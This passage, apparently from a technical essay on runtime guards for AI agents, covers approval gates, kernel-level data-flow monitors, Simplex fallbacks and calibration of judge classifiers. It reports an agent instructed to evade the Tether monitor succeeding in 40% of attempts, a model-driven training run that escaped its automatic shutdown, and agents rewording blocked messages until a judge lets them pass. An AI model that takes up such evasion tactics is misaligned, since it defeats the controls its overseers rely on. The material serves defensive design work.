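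The frameworks differed more on the other clauses. Both versions of LangGraph restart an interrupted step from its beginning, so an effect performed before the pause happens again after it. LlamaIndex, Microsoft and OpenAI avoid this by recording completed work. In all five Python frameworks, a tool running on a separate thread completed its effect after the caller had seen the cancellation. Timeouts varied most: OpenAI's kit does not allow a time limit on a tool it cannot interrupt, whereas CrewAI kept the caller waiting past the deadline and the effect still went ahead. This variety suggests that better designs are possible.

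Khan then connected four real models to LangGraph and ran each one 300 times on three tasks that tend to produce parallel calls. An effect took place during the pause in 133 runs with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with a DeepSeek model. The total was 215 of 1,200 runs. The effect took place every time a model proposed the parallel plan.

The test workflow nearly guaranteed that perfect rate by putting the approval on one branch and the effect on another. The 215 runs measure how often these models, since replaced by newer ones, bundle their calls on tasks chosen for the purpose. On τ-bench, an independent customer-service benchmark, the models mostly looked things up in parallel and acted one step at a time. None of the 71 batches that contained a consequential action also included a harmless lookup, although GPT-4o put several consequential actions together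 in 9 of its 52 such batches. On tasks that call for two actions, such as deploying software and notifying the team, GPT-4o issued both at once in all 500 runs. The failure may therefore be anywhere from rare to constant, depending on the deployment, and an owner can't rely on the model's usual behavior to prevent it.

### Why a more reliable engine does not solve this

Engineers often make workflows dependable with *durable execution*, in which an engine records every completed step so that a restarted workflow does not repeat it. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, the best-known engine of this type. Temporal prevented the repeated effects. Each step completed before the pause ran exactly once, even after Khan shut down the workflow's process and had a new process replay the whole history.

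Temporal did not fix the pause, since a parallel effect still went through while the workflow reported that it was awaiting a decision. Temporal's documentation does not promise that a pause will block such effects. Cancellation worked only for tasks that regularly report back to the engine, because they receive the cancellation when they report. A task that ran past its deadline could still complete its effect.

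Reliability alone cannot help if the branches of a step run at the same time and an approval suspends only its own branch. The effect on the other branch can then take place during the pause unless something makes it wait for the decision. That can be the framework's scheduler, which then has to run all consequential branches one after another, or a separate component that every effect must pass through just before it commits. A framework could contain such a component itself, but Khan puts it outside, where one gate serves every framework and does not depend on six development teams fixing their schedulers.

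### SoundGate

Khan's gate, SoundGate, is a small program that runs separately from the agent and its framework. A short wrapper around each tool, 22 lines in Python, asks the gate for permission and performs the effect only if the answer is "release". Each request names the run and carries a key that stays the same if the framework repeats the effect, such as "payment for invoice 812". The gate works through its checks in a fixed order:

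1. If somebody has cancelled the run, refuse. Khan calls this the fence.
2. If the gate has already released this key in this run, refuse the request as a duplicate.
3. If somebody has rejected this effect, refuse.
4. If the effect needs approval, hold it until a decision arrives.
5. Otherwise, release it and record the release.

If the $9,000 payment and the email from the earlier example are both marked as needing approval, the framework still runs the two branches in parallel, but both requests wait at the gate. If the manager rejects both, neither is carried out. If the manager approves both and the framework then repeats the step, the gate blocks the second pair of requests as duplicates. If the owner cancels the run, a leftover thread can keep calculating, but the fence blocks its payment request.

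The framework's pause didn't stop the effects because nothing in the tool's own code referred to it. They must wait for the gate because the wrapper puts the request for permission before the payment in the same piece of code, and no scheduling decision can reverse that order.

With the gate in place, none of the violations recurred on any of the six frameworks, and the 1,200 live runs produced no effects during a pause. The gate also seems to add little delay. In twenty τ-bench episodes, it released all twenty legitimate writes and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each, while a typical episode lasted about 37 seconds. Twenty writes are too few to establish how often it would wrongly refuse one. If the gate saves each decision to disk before responding, so that a crash cannot erase it, the typical delay rises to between 7 and 11 milliseconds under load.

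SoundGate's guarantee depends on several things outside the gate:

- The keys must be stable. If the framework makes a new key for every attempt, the gate cannot recognise a repeat. If two different payments share a key, it refuses the second, which is annoying but safe.
- Decisions must come from the right person. The gate checks a cryptographic signature on each one, but a manager whom somebody has deceived or coerced can still sign.
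- The wrapper must refuse when it cannot reach the gate. Otherwise, any outage would remove the protection.
- An action with several stages needs a decision at each stage that matters. If a manager approves the authorisation of a card payment and later rejects the charge, the authorisation stays on the card until somebody cancels it.

Above all, every consequential tool needs the wrapper. If a developer forgets one, that tool bypasses the gate and nobody notices. Khan therefore also ran the tools in an environment where the operating system blocks every network connection except those to the gate. A tool without the wrapper then fails with an error the first time somebody uses it, so developers find and fix the omission. Files, shared memory and local connections between programs need their own restrictions, which Khan tested separately.

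SoundGate does not count money, but a builder could add the $10,000 cap as another check at the same point. Parallel calls can defeat this check too. Suppose the supplier has received $7,500 today and the agent submits two $2,000 payments at once. If the warden tests both against the old total, each would bring it to $9,500, so both pass and the supplier receives $11,500. To prevent this, the warden has to test a payment and add it to the total as one indivisible operation before it checks the next request. SoundGate handles its requests one at a time for a similar reason.

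### What the operating system can add

The tool boundary works well when a tool does one thing and its arguments describe what it will do. But a coding agent mostly uses one tool, "run this command", and the command can be a script of any length. As the previous section explained, no algorithm can determine in general from a script's text what it will do, so the warden has to watch its effects as it runs.

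ContractWarden does this inside the Linux kernel, the part of the operating system that every program must call to open a file or use the network. A person marks each asset on a list as allowed, forbidden or "no egress". A program may read a "no egress" asset but may not use the network afterwards. The "no egress" mark spreads to any process that program starts, any file it writes and any program that later reads that file. This extends Schneider's rule "no message after a file read" to everything the contents might have reached. The agent's program cannot start until the policy is in place. The kernel then checks every transmission as well as every new connection, so a restricted program cannot send data over a connection that was already open.

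Cui and colleagues ran 19 security tests 30 times each, and all 570 runs met their criteria. The overhead is higher than SoundGate's. Programs that mainly opened and read files took about 12% longer on a virtual machine and between 36% and 62% longer on a physical one. The protection covers only the assets on the list and the channels the prototype supports, and it fails if an attacker takes over the kernel.

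### How Tether follows data from step to step

ContractWarden's rule is blunt, because a program that reads one restricted file loses the network for good. A more precise warden, which Google researchers built, keeps track of where the data went. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, describe an agent that may read a company's server inventory and may upload status reports to an outside website, but may not upload the inventory. The agent runs three commands:

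1. It uploads `report.txt`, which contains nothing confidential.
2. It copies the inventory over `report.txt`.
3. It uploads `report.txt` again.

The first and last commands are identical, so a warden that judges each command separately must allow both or refuse both. Tether allows the first upload and refuses the second.

Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system. It records the command's *system calls*, which are its requests to the operating system, and translates them into a set of eleven actions, such as "read", "copy" and "upload". It then checks these actions against the policy. If the policy permits them all, Tether applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise, it discards the copy. The copy can't contain the effects of network requests, so a local proxy holds every outgoing request until Tether has checked everything the command has done up to that point.

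Every file has a label, such as Public or Sensitive, and the agent has one too, for the most sensitive material it has seen. Writing σ(f) for the label of file f, T for the agent's label and ⊔ for the stricter of two labels, the main rules are roughly:

- reading f: T becomes T ⊔ σ(f)
- writing to f: σ(f) becomes σ(f) ⊔ T
- copying f to g: σ(g) becomes σ(f)

The copy in step 2 therefore makes `report.txt` Sensitive, and a rule that permits uploads only of Public material blocks step 3. Passing the inventory through more files would make no difference, because the label moves with each copy. The copy does not change the agent's own label, so the agent can still upload reports unrelated to the inventory.

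System calls do not show which bytes a program used. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second file as containing information from the first. This avoids missed leaks but sometimes blocks harmless work. For example, a search through every file on the machine opens the secret ones too, so Tether treats them all as read.

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks in which coding agents did ordinary work, sometimes with a harmful side task. Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs within its scope and wrongly flagged 74 of 1,590 harmless ones (4.7%). Fifty of those 74 involved edits to protected files that were not part of the task, which an owner might well want to hear about. On the same runs, a language model reviewer (the automatic mode of Anthropic's Claude Code) caught 91.6% of the harmful runs and flagged 9.7% of the harmless ones.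 When given Tether's policy, it caught 89.2% and flagged 3.5%.

The perfect score applies only to runs in which Tether could trace every action. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of the runs on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other were beyond any formal monitor, because the harm lay in the content, such as malicious code in a file the agent was allowed to edit. Many other runs involved databases or background processes, which Tether can block outright but cannot yet follow. The researchers also refined the policy on runs from the benchmarks, so the policy may flag more harmless work on unfamiliar tasks.

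Complete mediation also depends on Tether's translation of system calls into actions, because Tether cannot check an effect against the policy if it fails to recognise that effect. When the team instructed an agent to get past Tether, 40% of its attacks succeeded against an early version. None succeeded after the team repaired the gaps in tracing.

For the payments agent, the operating system and the tool boundary work best together. The operating system lets only the warden reach the bank, and the warden reads the recipient and amount, then applies the cap.

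### An alarm is not a stop

A system can detect a violation at once and still do nothing to prevent the next one. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost over $460 million this way on August 1, 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated and published the details in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

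Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones for the market. It still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, which relied on a counter to stop sending small orders once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the code without retesting the function. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old function, so when trading opened, the eighth server ran that function and kept sending small orders after the customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades.

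From about 8 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error. The emails were not designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Senior staff then saw large positions building up in an internal account that had a $2 million limit. People were simply expected to know the limit. The monitoring screen did not display it, gave no automatic alert, fell behind when trading was heavy and had no connection to the router. Another part of Knight's system had registered that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this on.

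No person watching that screen could have enforced the $2 million limit. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, having bought $3.5 billion of shares and sold $3.15 billion short. Spread evenly over 45 minutes, that is about $2.5 million a second, so the positions would have passed the limit in less than one second.

A warden between the router and the market could have done it with the payments rule in another form. For a customer order o and a new small order of q shares, it would check that

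filled(o) + outstanding(o) + q ≤ size(o).

If a customer wants 1,000 shares, and 900 have arrived while orders for the other 100 are still in the market, this check blocks any order for more. Outstanding orders count because they may still be filled, and the SEC criticised Knight's position limits for leaving them out. The SEC also noted that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Knight knew how to build an automatic stop, since one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down when they reached a loss limit.

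With no automatic stop and no procedure for halting the router, the technology staff tried to repair it while it was trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function on those servers as well.

An automatic stop can also fail. In September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring flagged a training run within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown did not work and the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI says it aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes and stop the run if staff cannot clear it in that time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The shutdown missed this target even though the alert came well within it.

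A shutdown command has to arrive and work when somebody needs it. A gate that releases each effect separately can instead halt the agent by releasing nothing more. Even a gate crash stops further effects, provided that the wrappers block them when the gate doesn't respond. The agent may keep computing, but it can no longer pay anyone. This method works only for effects that pass through the gate, and it cannot recall effects already released, so the bank will still complete a payment it accepted just before the halt.

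## Decide when to halt and what state halting leaves behind

When the warden halts the payments agent, the money stays in the account and the invoices stay unpaid until somebody deals with them. The account is in a *safe state*, which means its owner can leave it alone without breaking the invariant. Halting protects an invariant only if the system is in a safe state when it stops, or can still reach one.

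Many other systems can still cause harm after the warden halts the agent. Suppose an agent has borrowed money to buy $10 million of shares when it is halted. It places no new orders, but the share price keeps moving, so the loss can grow. If a car's driving software stops at 20 metres per second, the car keeps moving. In a nuclear reactor, control rods end the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off heat, at first about 6% or 7% of what the reactor produced at full power. For a large reactor, that is roughly 200 megawatts of heat that must be carried away. At Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling, and three cores melted.

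### Work back from the limit

For systems like these the warden has to act before the limit. It needs room for whatever gets worse before the halt takes hold, and for the cost of reaching a safe state afterwards:

trigger = limit − worst-case drift during the delay − worst-case cost of reaching a safe state

For the payments warden, both deductions are zero because it checks each payment before releasing it and an unsent payment needs no cleanup. It can therefore let the total reach $10,000.

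Now take a trading agent that may never lose more than $1,000,000. In the worst case it loses $20,000 a second, the halt takes 5 seconds to work, and selling everything in a hurry costs another $300,000. The warden must halt it at

1,000,000 − (5 × 20,000) − 300,000 = $600,000.

The loss may then reach $700,000 before the halt takes hold and $1,000,000 once everything is sold. If the warden waited for the loss to reach $1,000,000, it could grow to $1,400,000. Each extra second of delay lowers the trigger by $20,000. With a delay of 35 seconds, the trigger would be zero and the agent could not safely start trading.

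The delay must cover the whole time from when the loss crosses the trigger until the last order is out of the market, including the wait for the next measurement. It must also be the longest delay, not the usual one. Learned components make the longest delay harder to bound. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* that engineers optimise the software and chips that run neural networks for average speed, so response times vary widely. In their design, a missed deadline is itself a reason to take control away from the network.

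The figure of $20,000 a second is the weakest part of the calculation, because nothing limits how fast a price can fall. But the warden can limit how much a fall costs. Suppose the $20,000 comes from a $10 million holding whose price moves by at most 0.2% a second, and the $300,000 from a 3% loss on a rushed sale. If the warden caps the holding at $5 million, both deductions halve and the trigger rises to $800,000. The calculation still assumes the price moves by at most 0.2% a second, and a bad announcement overnight could push it past that before anyone can trade.

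Somebody also has to sell the agent's holdings. If the warden halts the agent at a $600,000 loss and does nothing else, the loss could pass $1,000,000 twenty seconds later.

The calculation for a vehicle has the same form, with distance in place of money. At speed v, with delay t and braking deceleration a, a vehicle needs

v × t + v² ÷ (2a)

to stop. At 20 m/s, with half a second's delay and braking at 5 m/s², it covers 10 metres before the brakes act and 40 metres while they slow it down. The warden must therefore start the stop at least 50 metres from the obstacle.

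Those 10 metres assume that the vehicle holds its speed during the delay. If the agent can accelerate at 3 m/s² until the brakes take over, the vehicle reaches 21.5 m/s and needs nearly 57 metres in total to stop. Without that acceleration, it needs 90 metres on a wet road that halves the braking, and 180 metres on a dry road at 40 m/s. The warden has to recompute the trigger point continually because it depends on speed and grip. If a person steps out 30 metres ahead, the vehicle can stop in time only if the warden has already kept its speed down.

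### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

Halting one trader leaves that trader with an open position while everyone else keeps trading. An exchange can halt everyone at once, and this seems to have helped in the flash crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Much of the early selling was in the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index that trades on an exchange owned by CME Group.

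Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the SEC jointly produced the official account, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. According to a trade-press summary, FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a single fund manager's algorithm sold about 35,000 E-Mini contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. In those minutes, investors with a longer-term reason to sell, including that manager, sold about 80,000 contracts, while investors with a longer-term reason to buy bought only about 50,000.

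Duffy (2010), the head of CME Group, told the Senate that at 2:45:28 the price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second. The gap between the best buying and selling prices, normally a quarter of a point, widened for an instant to 6.5 points. An automatic function called Stop Logic then paused trading in the contract for five seconds, during which traders could enter, change or cancel orders (CME Group, 2010). Trading resumed three-quarters of a point higher, at 1,056.75. According to CME Group, the price reached 1,097 within the next three minutes.

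CME Group has an interest in crediting its own safeguard, but the regulators also found that the market turned at the pause. Selling pressure eased after it and buying interest grew. The selling algorithm kept going until 2:51 into a rising market, so the recovery depended on buyers coming back. This is about as good as evidence from a single event gets, although nobody can know what would have happened without the pause, and traders who expect a halt may sell sooner to get out before it.

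The five-second pause was fairly harmless because orders stay in the queue and the exchange itself holds no position that could lose money. Traders still held positions, though, and the market for the underlying shares kept moving. CME Group told Congress that the E-Mini stopped falling at the pause while share prices kept falling steeply. Anyone relying on the futures to offset losses on shares was exposed for those seconds.

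A halt should therefore cover whatever is tightly linked to the thing that stops. Under the current rules in CME Group's *Velocity Logic*, the exchange suspends matching across the whole group of equity contracts and in the related options when the leading futures contract on a share index moves too fast.

### The Simplex architecture

A market can pause until buyers return, but something has to bring a moving car to a stop. In the Simplex architecture, an *advanced controller* normally runs the system. It may be a neural network, and it doesn't have to be verified. A *fallback controller* is simple and trusted but performs less well. A *decision module* chooses between them and has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still keep the system safe.

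The decision to halt depends on the *recoverable set*, the states from which the fallback can take over and keep the system within its limits. For the car whose fallback is to brake at 5 m/s², a state is recoverable if the distance to the obstacle is at least v² ÷ 10. At every step, the decision module predicts the state x′ that the advanced controller's next command would produce. It lets the command through if x′ is in the recoverable set and otherwise switches to the fallback. The module thus repeats the trigger calculation many times a second.

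The decision module rejects any command that might take the system out of the recoverable set and accepts all others. Sha notes that it need not check whether a command is correct. The Boeing 777 works on this principle. Its normal flight controller is complex and was new with the aircraft, while the secondary one uses control laws from the 747 that engineers had relied on for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

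Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, explain two ways to get this wrong. The first is to confuse stability with safety. A fallback may reliably bring a robot back to its path yet swing it into a wall on the way, so the recoverable set must exclude any state from which this could happen. The second is to return control to the advanced controller too soon. Two controllers that are each stable can produce an unstable system if they alternate too quickly, so the decision module waits for a minimum *dwell time* before switching back.

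### How far a proof about recovery carries

The recoverable set comes from a mathematical model, and the real system will differ from it. In October 2026 the same group, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, measured how much this matters in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. They used a delivery robot that had to stay within one metre of its path, as it would on a pavement. They deliberately made the main controller steer the wrong way and checked whether the fallback took over in time.

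In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the proof, it was enough to predict one control step ahead, or 0.05 seconds. The robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres. On the real robot one step was nowhere near enough:

| How far ahead the decision module looked | Largest deviation on the real robot |
|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 11.44 m |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | 2.31 m |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 1.11 m |
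| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 0.68 m |

Only the 15-step version kept the robot within a metre in every test. Looking further ahead works like a larger deduction in the trigger formula, because the fallback takes over earlier and has more room for whatever the model leaves out, such as wheel slip or slow motors. But the researchers found the number 15 by trial, the proof does not cover it, and a different surface might need 20.

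The checks took 0.028 milliseconds per decision on average and 4.13 at most, out of the 50 available. On an ordinary urban route, with a neural network driving and a 12-step look-ahead, the fallback took over about once per run for roughly a second, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path.

### Checking a stored plan at every step

The classic design needs a fallback that somebody has proved safe from every state in which it might take over. For complicated machines, such a proof is often out of reach. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement. Their fallback can be a neural network too, and can even be wrong, because the decision module checks each of its plans before relying on it. At every step:

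1. The advanced controller proposes its next command.
2. The fallback controller writes a plan that begins with that command and then takes the system to safety.
3. The decision module simulates the plan. If the plan never breaks a limit, and the system can repeat its last command indefinitely, the module stores the plan in place of the old one.
4. If the plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the module keeps the old plan.
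5. The system carries out the next command of whichever plan is in store.

Suppose a car's software requests acceleration, and the fallback's plan is to accelerate for one step and then brake to a standstill. If the simulated car stops short of the obstacle, the real car accelerates. Otherwise, the real car follows the plan from the previous step, which now begins with braking.

The safety proof is short. The system starts with a safe plan, the decision module only replaces a safe plan with another safe plan, and following a safe plan for one step leaves the rest of it safe. So the system always has a safe plan, whatever either controller does. The proof needs a correct decision module, an accurate model of the system (including any disturbances) and a safe plan at the start.

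A plan must end in something the system can keep doing, such as staying stopped at the roadside in the case of a car. Aircraft cannot stop in the air, so in the main case study the initial plan has them fly in circles that do not cross, which is safe for as long as the fuel lasts.

That study simulated groups of F-16s flying at 807 feet per second towards the centre of a circle, with a required separation of 1,500 feet. The fallback was a set of collision-avoidance neural networks designed mainly for two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other, while the full system, which added the stored plans, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With fifteen aircraft, the networks alone allowed a collision, while the full system kept every pair at least 1,500.5 feet apart. The full system also interfered less when there was less need. Four aircraft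 were safe either way, but the networks alone kept them 5,342 feet apart, while the full system let them pass at 1,600 feet, closer to their direct routes.

The simulation of each aircraft ran about 55 times faster than real flight, and the controllers chose a new course every two seconds. One processor simulating fifteen aircraft in turn could therefore simulate each only about seven seconds ahead between decisions. A real system would need to check the aircraft in parallel or fall back on stored plans fairly often.

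A system that often falls back to a safe plan can stay safe but fail at its task. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues had groups of robots cross a circle to the opposite side. If any part of the joint plan failed the check, all the robots followed their stored plans, which led them out of the circle. With 11 robots, 42% arrived. With 12, 8% arrived, and with 13 or more, none did. The group kept switching to the stored plans, recovering, trying again and switching back.

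The remedy was to let only some of the robots fall back. The decision module switches one robot to its stored commands, checks the combined plan, and switches another only if the check still fails. The arrival rate rose to 94% for 13 robots and 59% for 16, and the safety proof still holds because every combined plan has to pass the same check.

### Shields, filters and what they cost the optimiser

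Reinforcement learning researchers needed similar protection during training, when an agent learns by trial and error. In 2018 Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues proposed the *shield*, which a program generates from a safety rule written in temporal logic and a simplified model of the environment. At each step, a shield either offers the agent only the safe actions or lets it choose freely and replaces an unsafe choice.

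Shields of this kind need a model with a finite number of states. Later work moved towards *safety filters*, which handle continuous quantities such as position and speed directly. Some filters simulate the future before each action, some slow the system as it nears a boundary, and others compute the whole recoverable set in advance.

Many researchers expected filters to make agents worse at their jobs. An agent that does not know about the filter may keep pushing against it, and the constant corrections can produce jerky behaviour. As the theorem of Oh and colleagues shows, this cost can disappear in the long run. Write φ(s, a) for the action that the filter lets through when the agent proposes action a in state s. A perfect filter satisfies

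φ(s, a) = a, if a is safe in s,

and otherwise returns some safe action. To the agent, the filter is simply part of how the world works. Every safe action is still available, so the best safe strategy is too. An unsafe proposal has the same result and reward as the safe action that replaces it, so no strategy can gain by making one. The best strategy in the filtered world is therefore also the best safe strategy in the real one.

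The theorem has conditions, and a builder should check each of them:

- The filter must be perfect. One that also blocks actions from which the agent could have recovered is still safe but rules out some strategies, possibly the best one.
- Training must start in a state that some strategy can keep safe forever.
- The environment must respond in the same way throughout, and rewards must have an upper and a lower bound. A market in which other traders adapt breaks this condition.
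- The learning method must be one that would find the best strategy in an ordinary environment. The theorem does not say how long this takes.
- The same filter must run after training. An agent that trained behind a filter never felt the consequences of an unsafe action and has no reason to avoid proposing one.

The payments warden is close to a perfect filter. It blocks excessive payments and lets all others through. If the agent can see the day's totals and its suppliers behave steadily, it does as well as the best strategy that respects the cap.

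A perfect filter for a machine is much harder to obtain. Computing the largest safe set exactly is impractical beyond about six continuous dimensions, and the benchmark that Oh and colleagues used has more than 40. They therefore trained neural networks to approximate the set and a fallback, and compared two filters. The first relied on the network's estimate of whether a state was safe, and it let some violations through, although fewer than either unfiltered method. The second simulated the fallback before each action and allowed the action only if the simulated car came to rest safely. It had no violations, and it worked because a stationary car is always safe in that benchmark.

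### When the move to a safe state does the harm

On a real street, neither staying stopped nor moving out of the way is always safe. On October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked hard but hit her at 18.6 mph, according to Smart Cities Dive, which drew on a technical analysis of the accident. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

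Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains why. After a collision, the software chose between staying put and pulling out of traffic, based on the impact's location and apparent severity. It misclassified this collision as a side impact, for which it was set to pull over. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 units and changed it so the car would stay put in the same situation. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2023), noted more generally that further movement after a crash can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash.

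The taxi had already stopped and could have waited for help. A warden that could only keep the wheels still would have done better than the fallback did. Checking a stored plan in simulation would probably not have prevented the harm, because driving gently to the kerb would have appeared safe in a simulation that didn't include a person under the car.

Staying put can also cause problems. Before the accident, people had complained that Cruise's taxis got stranded and obstructed emergency vehicles, which is presumably why engineers want a car to pull over. Mistakes in choosing between staying put and pulling over are also hard to find by testing. Cruise took about three weeks to search driving records and run simulations, and then estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

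The accident supports the critics who say that a warden with a fallback has become a controller. The supporters' claim that a warden's worst error is an unnecessary stop is true only where stopping is safe from every state the warden permits, as it is for payments. An unnecessary stop can cause a crash on a motorway, and an unnecessary manoeuvre can cause one anywhere.

The critics tend to confuse how much power the warden has with how much it has to compute. Mehmood and colleagues' decision module only simulates plans made elsewhere and stores the ones that pass, so only the simulator and the list of limits have to be trustworthy. The simulator can be large for a fighter aircraft, and because the module can steer, it can still cause harm if its model is wrong or a pedestrian goes undetected.

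A builder can often reduce the need for a fallback by changing the system. A delivery robot that moves at walking pace can usually just stop. A trading agent that is allowed only a small position has little to unwind. If a position needs unwinding, a separate program can do it under a rule that every order must bring the holding closer to zero without crossing it. A warden can enforce that rule just by refusing orders that break it, so a faulty unwinding program could sell too slowly or at a bad price but could not build up a new position. Adding a minimum price would prevent the worst sales, but in a falling market nothing might sell and the loss would keep growing.

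## Set the error rates when the invariant needs judgement

Suppose the payments agent also answers email, and its owner adds the rule "never send private data to an unapproved person". The warden can check the recipient exactly, by looking them up on a list, but whether a message contains private data depends on what it means. A pattern search will find a bank account number but miss "Dana is having the same operation as her mother", which is also private.

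The warden therefore needs a *judge*, a classifier that reads a proposed action and estimates whether it breaks the rule. Most judges are language models, and all judges make mistakes. Some violations will get through, so a rule that relies on a judge cannot be a hard invariant in the full sense, and the owner has to decide how many violations are tolerable.

Running the exact part first helps, because emails to approved people can then go out without being judged, so the judge has fewer chances to make a mistake.

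### Miss rate, false-block rate and the frontier

The judges that Ray studies give each action a score, and the warden blocks every action whose score reaches a threshold. The *miss rate*, β, is the share of violations that the warden lets through. The *false-block rate* is the share of permitted actions that it refuses. A lower threshold means fewer misses and more false blocks. A judge that scores emails from 0 to 100 might behave like this:

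| Block at or above | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 30% | 2% |
| 50 | 10% | 15% |
| 20 | 1% | 60% |

The owner can choose any row but cannot combine the 1% from the last row with the 2% from the first. The *frontier* is the lowest false-block rate that any rule could achieve at each miss rate with the information available.

Ray's Theorem 2 uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result from statistics, to identify the rule that reaches the frontier. The rule ranks every message the warden might see by the ratio of how common it is among violations to how common it is among permitted emails. It then blocks messages, starting with the highest ratio, until the miss rate is low enough. Any other rule with the same miss rate blocks something with a lower ratio and lets through something with a higher one, so swapping the two would reduce the false blocks.

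So no wrapper can beat the frontier if it uses the same information. Once a judge is on the frontier, the owner gains nothing by asking it to reconsider, polling several judges or adding rules. Real judges usually fall short of the frontier, so these measures can still help a little. Ray measures how well a judge discriminates by its *AUC*, the probability that it scores a random violation higher than a random permitted action (50% is guessing and 100% is perfect). Averaging the scores of three judges gave an AUC of 83.9%, compared with 81.4% for the best single judge.

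New information can help much more, because it moves the frontier. Ray built 123 pairs of cases with identical actions and instructions. In each pair, one instruction came from the user and the other from a tool's output, which has no authority to give orders. A judge that sees only the action has to guess which case is unauthorised. When also shown where the instruction came from, a 7-billion-parameter judge gave the unauthorised case the higher score in 116 pairs. A half-billion-parameter judge scored both cases the same every time, so the judge also has to be capable of using the information.

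### Small miss rates add up

If a judge misses each violation with probability β, and the misses are independent, it catches all of H violating attempts with probability (1 − β)^H. The probability of at least one miss is therefore

1 − (1 − β)^H.

| Violating attempts | Chance of at least one miss, if β = 1% | β that keeps the total to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.51% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.05% |
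| 1,000 | 99.996% | 0.005% |

A judge that catches 99 violations in 100 will more likely than not miss at least one over 100 attempts. To keep the chance of any miss over those attempts to 5%, it can miss only about one violation in 2,000.

H is the number of violating attempts, so an agent that rarely breaks the rule takes longer to reach these figures. If 2% of its emails are violations, it makes 100 violating attempts in about 5,000 emails, and the chance of a miss is then 63% again.

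The formula assumes that misses are independent. If the agent resends the same message and the judge always gives it the same score, a hundred attempts are no more dangerous than one. An agent that rewords each refused message gets a new chance every time, and it may learn which wordings pass. Without independence, the owner knows only that the total risk is at most H × β.

False blocks accumulate too, and usually faster, because most of what an agent does is permitted. Suppose an agent writes 10,000 emails to unapproved people and 10 of them contain private data. A judge with a 1% miss rate and a 5% false-block rate will probably stop all 10, along with about 500 harmless ones. About 98% of the blocked emails are harmless, so whoever reviews them may soon stop reading carefully.

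If the warden blocks whenever either of two judges objects, the second judge can catch violations the first misses, but it can also add false blocks. If each judge misses 10% of violations, together they miss between 0% and 10%, depending on how often they miss the same ones. Their combined false-block rate can be as high as the sum of their separate rates.

### What a conformal certificate guarantees

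The owner does not know the true miss rate and has to set the threshold from examples. *Conformal calibration* is a method for doing this with a guarantee. In the version in Ray's Theorem 4, the owner:

1. Chooses δ, the acceptable probability that a run contains any miss, and H, the largest number of actions in a run. The target miss rate for each action is δ/H.
2. Collects n actions known to break the rule and has the judge score them.
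3. Calculates k = (n + 1) × δ/H, rounded down.
4. Sets the threshold at the k-th lowest of the n scores.

For a single action with a 5% target and 199 known violations, k is 10. A new violation is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. It gets through only if it ranks among the lowest ten, which has a probability of 10 in 200, or 5%.

This works with any judge, however poor, but future violations must be *exchangeable* with the collected ones, meaning that shuffling the two together would change no probabilities. The guarantee fails if staff invented the examples and the agent leaks data in ways they didn't think of. It also fails if the agent or an attacker adapts to the judge. Even when it holds, the guarantee applies to the average miss rate over all the example sets the owner might have collected, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold with a higher miss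 rate.

The certificate limits only misses, so a warden can satisfy it by blocking everything. The procedure blocks everything when k is zero, because there are too few examples to justify letting any action through. For a run of 100 actions and a total risk of 5%, the owner needs at least 1,999 known violations to avoid this. With exactly 1,999, the threshold is the lowest score among them, so a single violation that looks innocent can make the warden block a large share of ordinary work.

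Ray also describes a version that calibrates on whole runs. It does not divide the target by H, and 19 recorded runs are enough to avoid blocking everything at a 5% target. But it requires future runs to resemble the recorded ones from beginning to end, which is a strong assumption for an agent that learns.

### A test of 23 judges

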